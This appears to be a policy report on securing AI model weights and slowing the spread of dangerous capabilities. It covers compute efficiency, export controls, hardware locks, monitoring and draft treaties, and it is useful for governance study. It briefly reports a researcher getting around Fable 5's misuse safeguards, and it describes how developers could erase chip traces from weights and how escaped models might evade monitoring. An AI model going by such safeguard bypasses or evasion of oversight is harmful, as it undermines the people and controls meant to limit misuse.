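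A thief can also make gains in four months that last much longer. A state that stole a model very good at hacking could use it to plant hidden access in other countries' networks and keep that access after the model was out of date. It could also study the weights to improve its own models.

A copy's age matters less for oversight than whether it has a skill that stays dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. During a halt on training stronger models, a copy of one of the last models trained before the halt would also remain among the best in the world until other developers reached its level within the size limit. Governments planning a halt therefore have a reason to secure those last models especially well, even though stealing one wouldn't break the limit on training.

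### Why perfect security would not contain a capability for ever

Even if no weights ever escaped, others could eventually train an equivalent model with less compute. Suppose a new capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, five times California's threshold of 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the required compute falls below a threshold T after ln(5 × 10^26 ÷ T) ÷ ln(g) years. For California's threshold and a threefold yearly gain, that is ln 5 ÷ ln 3 years, or about a year and a half.

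| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the run fits under 10^26 FLOP | Time until it fits under 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.3 years | 5.6 years | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 0.9 years | 2.2 years | 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

Scher and Thiergart cite the threefold estimate, and the other two rows show how much the result depends on the rate. Ord estimates that the cost of training an equivalent model falls about fourfold a year, but that figure includes cheaper chips. Cheaper chips let more people afford a run without reducing the FLOP it requires, so they don't move the run below a threshold.

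Existing models show that training has become more efficient, but not how fast. Kimi K2.5 came out a little under three years after GPT-4 and is estimated to have taken just over a quarter as much training compute. If the two were equally good, efficiency would have improved about 1.6-fold a year. K2.5 scores much higher, so the true rate must have been faster, though some of its ability may have come from distillation.

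The last column of the table shows why a regulator can't simply keep lowering the threshold. After five years of threefold annual gains, about 260 high-end chips running at full speed could complete the run in three months. With sixfold annual gains, eight chips could do it, too few for a practical reporting rule to cover. These are long extrapolations, and progress could slow. Some abilities may also benefit less than others, and outsiders would need to know the improved methods, which leading developers try to keep secret.

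Efficiency gains also help the leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an "access effect", where more developers can afford a model with a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", where every developer gets better performance for the same investment. In their example, a company that spends heavily on compute is the first to reach some capability X. By the time further efficiency gains allow a company with a moderate budget to reach X, the first company has a substantially better model.

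A regulator who watches the largest training runs is still likely to see new dangerous capabilities first, even as older ones spread to developers below the compute threshold. Limiting a rival's compute can also still keep it behind the leader. If training efficiency triples each year, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute would take about a year and a half to match a given model, and the leader could use that time to move further ahead.

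A halt prevents leading developers from using more compute to stay ahead. Everyone below the ceiling can still use better methods, so the strongest permitted models keep improving and smaller developers gradually reach the same level. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, an international body would have to lower a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to hold abilities at 2026 levels.

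### What the delay is for

Weight security and training controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months or perhaps a few years. People who accept this still disagree about whether governments should try to extend the delay as long as possible or use it to prepare.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for non-proliferation, which means keeping AI that could help with catastrophic attacks away from terrorists and other malicious groups. They proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. The case for such a plan is that enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try, and that a single successful biological attack could kill thousands or millions.

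In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of these premises but thinks the plan would fail beyond a couple of years. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models, whatever they can do at the time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. The most advanced models need ever larger clusters, which governments can find, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year until a model that has it can run on a gaming computer.

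Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon keeps falling. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a government trying to contain a fixed AI capability would have to watch more and more people and would catch a smaller share of them. She thinks chip export controls can't stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit how many countries and companies can build the largest clusters.

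Toner instead proposes treating the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

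She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay open release, and researchers can forecast dangerous skills earlier. Training controls can help with the forecasts. If training takes three months, testing two and the open-weight lag another four, a government that requires notice before a large run has nine months to prepare instead of four.

A longer buffer helps only if defenders use the extra time and need more than they already have. Suppose attackers get a new skill four months after the first warning. If software companies need three months to distribute a fix, it arrives in time and a further delay adds little. If hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable equipment, they are exposed for 20 months. Delaying the skill by another four months would reduce that to 16, as long as the hospitals kept replacing equipment during the delay.

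The most serious objection to adaptation is that some threats may have no adequate defence. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. Toner herself warns that buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that new techniques could suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines smarter than humans that nobody controls.

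She disagrees with advocates of non-proliferation partly over how long it should last. She has found that many of them, if pressed, mean delaying open release by a year or two, stopping China from stealing American models, and giving defenders a head start. She supports limited delays of this kind but rejects indefinite non-proliferation, which she reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as defending.

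Their separate plan for rival states relies on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any other that tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Barnett and Scher point out that this requires an unusual level of security, high enough to keep weights safe from criminals and terrorists but low enough to let rival states observe and sabotage each other's projects. A developer that reached SL5 could make this deterrence harder to maintain.

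Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, emphasize preparation even more. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the case for "resilience" that they first made in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Resilience means improving society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. It would protect a hospital equally against a stolen model, a published one and a human hacker, so it doesn't depend on keeping weights secure.

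Kapoor and Narayanan consider non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the damage would be greater where governments had neglected other defences. They also expect the restrictions to escalate, from open weights to access through servers and perhaps to the movement of researchers. They cite encryption software as a precedent. The US government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but it later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

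Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that programs anyone could download have for years outperformed humans at finding software flaws. Defenders adopted these tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers could take down major websites for a time in the early internet, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

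That concession exposes Kapoor and Narayanan to a difficult objection. Elsewhere, they argue that AI changes the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt it, and they accept that attackers don't face this obstacle. Hospitals and schools do face it, so if a new hacking skill becomes public four months after it first appears, attackers may have years to use it before the slowest defenders are ready. Resilience also requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the US government handles all three badly. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who by their account argues that some of AI's risks are unknown even to its developers and that this justifies extraordinary regulation.

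They still accept that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run, and describe testing models before release as a modest measure that could give defenders more time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also present adaptation as a complement to controls on development and access. They expect those controls to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Lennart Heim, one of the main advocates of governing AI through compute, co-authored the paper.

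For cyberattacks, a few months of delay help only if someone repairs systems in that time. The case for a longer delay is stronger for biological weapons, because vaccines and stockpiles may take years and one failure could be catastrophic. But the efficiency figures suggest that governments could not count on even strict controls to hold back a given capability for a decade.

### What published weights can show about chips

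Open release has also given governments a new way to check whether chip controls are working. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of six open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. He found traces in the weights of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require an American licence for export to China.

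The traces come from the random numbers that a developer fills a network with before training. A program generates them from a starting number, the seed, which always gives the same sequence. The chip divides this work among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example. With 48 workers, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the same worker fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

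Training changes most of these numbers but can leave a few untouched, such as the weights for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for matches to the surviving numbers and tested the best ones on weights he had left out of the search. He used a statistical model to estimate that the strongest match from chance alone would be about 8 standard deviations. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

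The layouts identify groups of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 processing units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the 148-unit layout. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched the 152-unit layout.

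DePue also tried to recreate the numbers on real hardware. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights exactly, and a Hopper H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 could not, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A rented GB200, another Blackwell product, matched all 13 rows that DePue tested from Kimi K3.

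DePue's group tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the results matched the disclosures in every case. The group also found traces of Hopper chips, rather than Blackwell, in the newest models it examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun.

One alternative explanation is AMD hardware, which also needs a licence for export to China. AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, and DePue found that it produces the same layouts if the user switches on only 148 or 152 of them. He ruled this out for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently. Of 377 surviving values on which the two differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He can't exclude AMD for the other five models but considers it very unlikely, since a developer would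 have had to configure its chips in the same odd way across a whole cluster.

A separate study, *SeedPrints*, supports the general idea. It found that a network's seed gives it slight biases before training, and that researchers can detect these biases throughout training. The evidence comes from the model's predictions, so it doesn't test DePue's method of identifying chips.

Outside confirmation is still limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he hasn't named them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that by 14 November the public code covered only some of the models, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment from the four companies, and no one appears to have published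 a technical rebuttal.

The analysis shows which kind of chip created the starting numbers, but a developer could then have trained the model on other chips. If the same chips created the starting numbers and trained the models, DePue's group estimates that five training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000, though it says it isn't confident in these counts. The sixth model, K3.1-Pro, inherited its traces from K3.

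Nobody can tell from the weights alone where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, either. As far as Tom's Hardware could tell, Chinese companies may legally rent Blackwell chips in other countries. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Such a trip defeats the purpose of denial without any theft or smuggling, because the weights can enter China even if the chips never do.

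Chip controls can still have an effect where governments enforce them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $600 million of exports to China. Barik cites Epoch AI's view that this gap is consistent with smuggling, though not proof of it. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for advanced AI chips in July 2025, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

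DePue's method gives a government evidence that it could otherwise get only from informants, trade records or intelligence. But it works only on weights that outsiders can examine, so a company can withhold this evidence by no longer publishing its weights, or hide the traces before publishing. Months before DePue's report, a US official predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips before releasing its next model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. V4-Flash evidently still had them, but DePue found none in its successor, V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed them or changed its software for another reason. Now that the method is public, a developer could probably defeat it by overwriting the unused weights with new random numbers.

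## Laws, hardware locks and monitoring that could keep control of weights

American developers largely decide for themselves how well to protect their weights and whether to publish them. The government could limit these choices by law. Engineers could make copied weights useless without a key, and inspectors could look for computers running copies that developers no longer control.

### Export licences for weights

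An export control makes it illegal to send an item abroad, or give it to certain people, without a licence. A control on model weights binds developers, cloud hosts and their employees, so it can limit how many organisations hold a copy and how many places it could leak from. It does little against theft, because thieves don't follow licensing rules.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced US export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the rule required a licence for exports to any country, and officials would normally refuse licences outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips, so those companies would have needed American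 permission to export their best closed models.

The rule exempted published weights, so a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one partner in Brazil could have posted them online for everyone without one. Just Security connects the exemption with the backlash against California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and argues that controls on open models would be porous and might reduce American influence.

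In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, as part of a new rule on rented chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government never enforced the controls on weights, so there is no record of how well they would have worked.

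The US also attaches conditions on weights to chip sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. One condition is that cloud companies receiving the chips must commit not to transfer weights trained on them. The department would find a breach hard to detect, since a file can cross a border unnoticed. The condition has also had little chance to work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

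### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Three days later the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to both models.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher who found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'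 nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

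The law firm Mayer Brown considers this use of the powers novel (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). The department had written controls on weights before, but never on a model as such. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it needed new authority. The military-intelligence power also concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

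Anthropic also disputed the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the reported technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its reasons. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

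On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored both models the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters.

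The order restricted use of the models through hosted services, which can reduce distillation and misuse by customers, but it did not make the weights harder to steal. It worked within hours because users depended on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

Most critics objected to how the government had acted. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the government had shown it was willing to withdraw the best American models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Duncan (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members asked whether other companies should expect similar treatment. Anthropic said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

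Chris McGuire, a former White House official, credited the administration with recognising that powerful models need regulation. But in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* he pointed out that the order kept Canadians from using American models while loopholes still let the chips that produce such models reach China. The order was therefore poorly suited to keeping China from gaining similar abilities, if that was its purpose.

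Critics also warned that customers would switch to models that the United States cannot turn off. In August, five Democratic senators wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise may have had other causes. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, a strong model, the day after the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports more cautiously that the suspension renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology.

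### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the government clearer powers over dangerous models. None of those below had become law by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports. Let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. | Introduced in June. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it. |
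| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court. | Under negotiation in September, with no published text. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require covered companies to maintain a way to shut down their AI systems. | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it. |
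| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. | Introduced in both houses in September. |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them. | Supporters want to add it to the annual defence bill. |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the bans and the shutdown duties. Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) describes the Senate talks, and Lau and colleagues cover the chip provisions.

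A power to block releases would let officials prevent open release, provided they used it before publication. The Kill Switch Act would also in effect prohibit publishing weights if it required a company to be able to shut down every copy of its model, including downloaded ones, but it would not affect open release if it covered only the company's own systems.

Stopping theft would take a different kind of law. Congress could, for example, forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP until the developer had reached SL3, and require a higher level if tests showed the model was dangerous. The rule could also cover cloud companies and other partners, which would reduce leaks. Developers would have to pay for the security and slow some of their research, and inspectors would need confidential access to the developers' systems. SL1 to SL3 are much closer to ready than SL5, which RAND considered unattainable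 in 2024.

Harsher penalties for stealing weights would add less. Prosecutors can already punish some insiders for stealing AI secrets, as the conviction of a former Google employee shows, and hackers working for a foreign government from their own country rarely face trial in an American court.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses while President Trump remains in office, and Crowell & Moring expect this divided government to make new laws uncertain. Restrictions on chips may come sooner, because House leaders from both parties have supported adding them to the defence bill.

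A law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

### Controls after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they restrict access to large numbers of advanced chips, because they can no longer restrict access to the weights.

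The United States put this approach into practice with a rule on chips that foreign companies rent, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country. It also covers subsidiaries of such companies.

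The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip ran nonstop at 10^15 operations a second, 750 of them would take about five months to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to complete one of 10^26. The Chinese engineers who took training data to Malaysia in suitcases had rented about 300 servers. If each server had the usual eight chips, the engineers would have used about 2,400 chips, more than three times the limit.

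The same limit allows a lot of inference. Artificial Analysis measured 1.4 DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents per chip on the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. At that rate, 750 chips could run about 1,000 agents at once. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that several data centres count together if they share computing resources or workloads. Large training runs usually need this sharing, but copies of a finished model can run separately, so a company could try to stay below the limit at each of several centres and still run many more copies in total.

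The rule is in force and applies to chips already installed abroad as well as to new sales. But it may face the same legal objection as the June order. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. The rule also does not cover chips inside China or Chinese customers who rent less than the limit, so it can slow large-scale use of published weights but not small operations.

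### Encrypting weights so that a copy needs a key

Developers could prevent some escapes from mattering by making the file useless on its own. In model locking, a chip can run a model only after an outside party provides a key. It could work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them or sending them to anyone.
2. A chip proves which chip it is and what software it is running by signing a message with a secret built into it. Engineers call this attestation.
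3. The key-holder checks that the chip is on an approved list and that the user has permission.
4. The key-holder sends the key in a form that only that chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area and runs the model. When the permission expires, it must ask again.

A thief who copied a 525-gigabyte model protected in this way would have what looks like random data. A typical key is 256 bits long and has about 10^77 possible values, so guessing it is hopeless. The thief would instead have to steal the key, break into an approved chip, or trick the key-holder.

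Locking would also help against leaks. If Mistral's customer had received only encrypted weights, the public could not have run the miqu files that the customer's employee posted. A developer could also let twenty partners run a model without giving any of them a usable copy. However, the partners would all depend on similar chips, so a single flaw in the chip design could expose the weights at every site.

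Keys are also much easier to smuggle out than weights. A connection limited to 32 kilobits a second would take about four years to send the weights but less than a hundredth of a second to send a 256-bit key. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore slow the theft of the encrypted file but don't protect the key, which must stay inside hardware that no employee or ordinary program can read.

Who holds the key matters just as much. If the developer holds it, a corrupt insider may be able to release it. If a government holds it, that government can switch the model off. A common solution is to split the key among several parties. Suppose three organisations hold shares, any two can unlock the model, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of losing its share to a thief. The chance that a thief gets two shares in a year is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key-holder, and no single party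 could switch the model off.

Parts of this technology already exist in some data-centre chips, which can encrypt data during use and attest to the software they are running. Chipmakers designed these features mainly to protect a customer from other software in a shared data centre. The features offer less protection against a state that can cut the chip open or measure its electrical signals in its own laboratory. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that chips could protect the keys well enough.

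The lock must also cover training, because developers regularly save copies of the weights during a run in case something fails. A single unencrypted copy from late in the run would be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model.

### Keeping the weights inside sealed hardware

A secure weight module would store the weights and run the model inside one sealed unit. The weights would enter once, and after that only prompts and answers could pass in or out. If someone opened the unit, it would erase the weights or the key that protects them.

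A hacker who took over the server housing such a module could send it questions but would find no weights file to copy. A thief who stole the module itself would have a working model only if the module could run without outside permission. The best design would therefore combine the sealed module with a lock, so that a stolen module would stop working when its permission expired.

Like analog and in-memory chips, modules would suit finished models better than training. A large model would need many sealed chips with protected connections between them, and repairs would be harder because technicians couldn't inspect the contents. Researchers who need to look inside the network would need a separate, heavily guarded copy, and someone could steal that copy or one left over from training. Modules for models of this size are at an earlier stage than locking, which can build on existing chip features.

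Neither locks nor modules can prevent distillation, because users still receive the model's answers. They also cannot protect weights that a developer has published unencrypted.

Developers could still offer a compromise by publishing encrypted weights that run only on approved chips. A hospital could then run a model on its own machines and keep patients' data there, while the developer kept unapproved users out. But most researchers would lose the ability to inspect or alter the model, and the hospital would still need permission to run it.

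### What monitoring can observe

If locks fail or a developer publishes the weights, authorities can try to find the computers that run the model. How much they could learn depends on where those computers are.

| Where the model runs | What somebody could record | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Account details, questions and answers | Users' real identities, if they use false accounts |
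| Rented cloud servers | Customer's identity, number of chips, hours of use, network traffic | The model and the questions, if the customer encrypts them |
| Privately owned AI chips | Location and amount of use, if the chips can report them | Almost everything, on chips without such features |
| Laptops and gaming computers | Very little | Almost everything |

Cloud companies can identify customers most easily. The November rule requires chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns or controls them. If a centre refuses to provide enough information, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve. These checks can show that a Chinese company is renting 1,000 chips, but not whether the chips are running a stolen model.

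A cloud company could look for signs of whether a customer is training a model or running one. Constant traffic between thousands of chips suggests a large training run, while inference traffic rises and falls as people ask questions. But these patterns would not distinguish a stolen model from a lawful one of similar size.

The provider would have to examine the weights to make that distinction. A developer that discovered a theft would still have the original weights and could supply a digital fingerprint of them for comparison. A simple fingerprint of the file would fail if the thief changed one number. The thief could also reorder the network's internal units and their connections, which would change the files but not the model's answers. A useful test would have to identify the model despite such changes, and the provider would need access to the customer's unencrypted data.

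Encryption makes inspection harder, because the protected areas on a chip that stop cloud workers from stealing a model's weights can also prevent them from detecting a stolen model. A regulator could allow encrypted work only if the chip attested that it was running an approved model. But every small company with its own fine-tuned model would then need approval, or a way to prove that its model was harmless.

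False alarms would add to the cost. Suppose a million rented servers are running AI models and ten of them use an escaped copy. A test that catches 99% of escaped copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of other servers would find nearly all ten. But it would also flag about 1,000 servers without one, so roughly 99% of the investigations would be of innocent customers.

Monitoring built into the chips could cover privately owned hardware too. For example, a trusted computer nearby could send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Location checks can help detect smuggled hardware, but they don't reveal which model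 a chip is running.

The main limit on these measures is that running a copy of a model takes so few chips. People already own many chips that lack monitoring features, and a private server can run a downloaded model offline. Scher and Thiergart warned that even a long effort to put restrictions on most AI chips would miss consumer devices.

Monitoring is more promising against large operations. The roughly 71,000 H200s that could run 100,000 research agents would need buildings, power and a supply chain. A government might notice a rival assembling that many chips and ask what they were for, but it would have little chance of noticing a single server used for hacking.

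### Treaties and the weights that already exist

An international agreement could combine limits on training with rules for existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, published a detailed draft of such an agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would ban further training of a finished model if it used more than 10^23 FLOP. Members would move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to facilities that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

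The proposed ceiling is below the amount of compute used to train many existing models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 38 times the compute that the ceiling would allow. But the draft treaty is meant to preserve access to current AI services, so their weights would remain in use. Published weights would also stay on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. The treaty would mainly prevent people from building stronger successors and would bring large clusters under inspection.

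Developers could still improve existing weights without exceeding the limit on further training. Teaching Qwen to reason took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/4,000 of the limit. Training V4-Pro on all of Alibaba's alleged exchanges with Claude would take about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of the limit. The ban on research could discourage such work, but inspectors would struggle to detect small experiments.

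Under the chip limit, an owner could also keep a server with eight H200s outside the monitored facilities, because it counts as only about eight H100s. Such a server can run V4-Pro. A treaty meant to control existing closed models as well would have to keep their weights secure, for example at the few inspected sites that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The hardware checks would also have to work even if the countries hosting the chips tried to defeat them, which is harder than ordinary law enforcement. A country outside the coalition could still run any weights it had and, with enough chips, try to train new models.

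### Who would bear the costs

The closer monitoring comes to a user's questions, the more private information it collects. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and said this policy had real downsides for its relationships with customers. A hospital or law firm may be unable to accept that condition. Checking a renter's identity or the number of chips it uses reveals much less, so regulators could start with those checks and require closer inspection only for very large clusters or models that have failed a safety test.

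Rules can also favour large companies. A leading developer can afford SL4 security, special chips and government evaluations more easily than a start-up can. Hardware locks would give an advantage to the chip-makers that the key-holders approved, and a dominant company could help write the technical standard to exclude its competitors. Splitting the keys among independent parties and publishing the standard would reduce this risk, but small developers would still have to pay to comply.

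At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that both foreign economies and American companies would suffer if the United States could turn off AI "from one day to the next". The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters can avoid this requirement if they file reports. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore find it harder to buy chips than an American competitor building in Malaysia.

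The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI development, according to National Law Review. If both governments restricted published weights, other countries could lose their most independent way to use strong models. Gomes proposes hardware checks instead, but these would also make other countries dependent if only American or Chinese organisations held the keys. Giving other countries a share in the keys and a right to appeal would make it harder for one government to cut them off, although a group of key-holders might take longer to stop a dangerous model.
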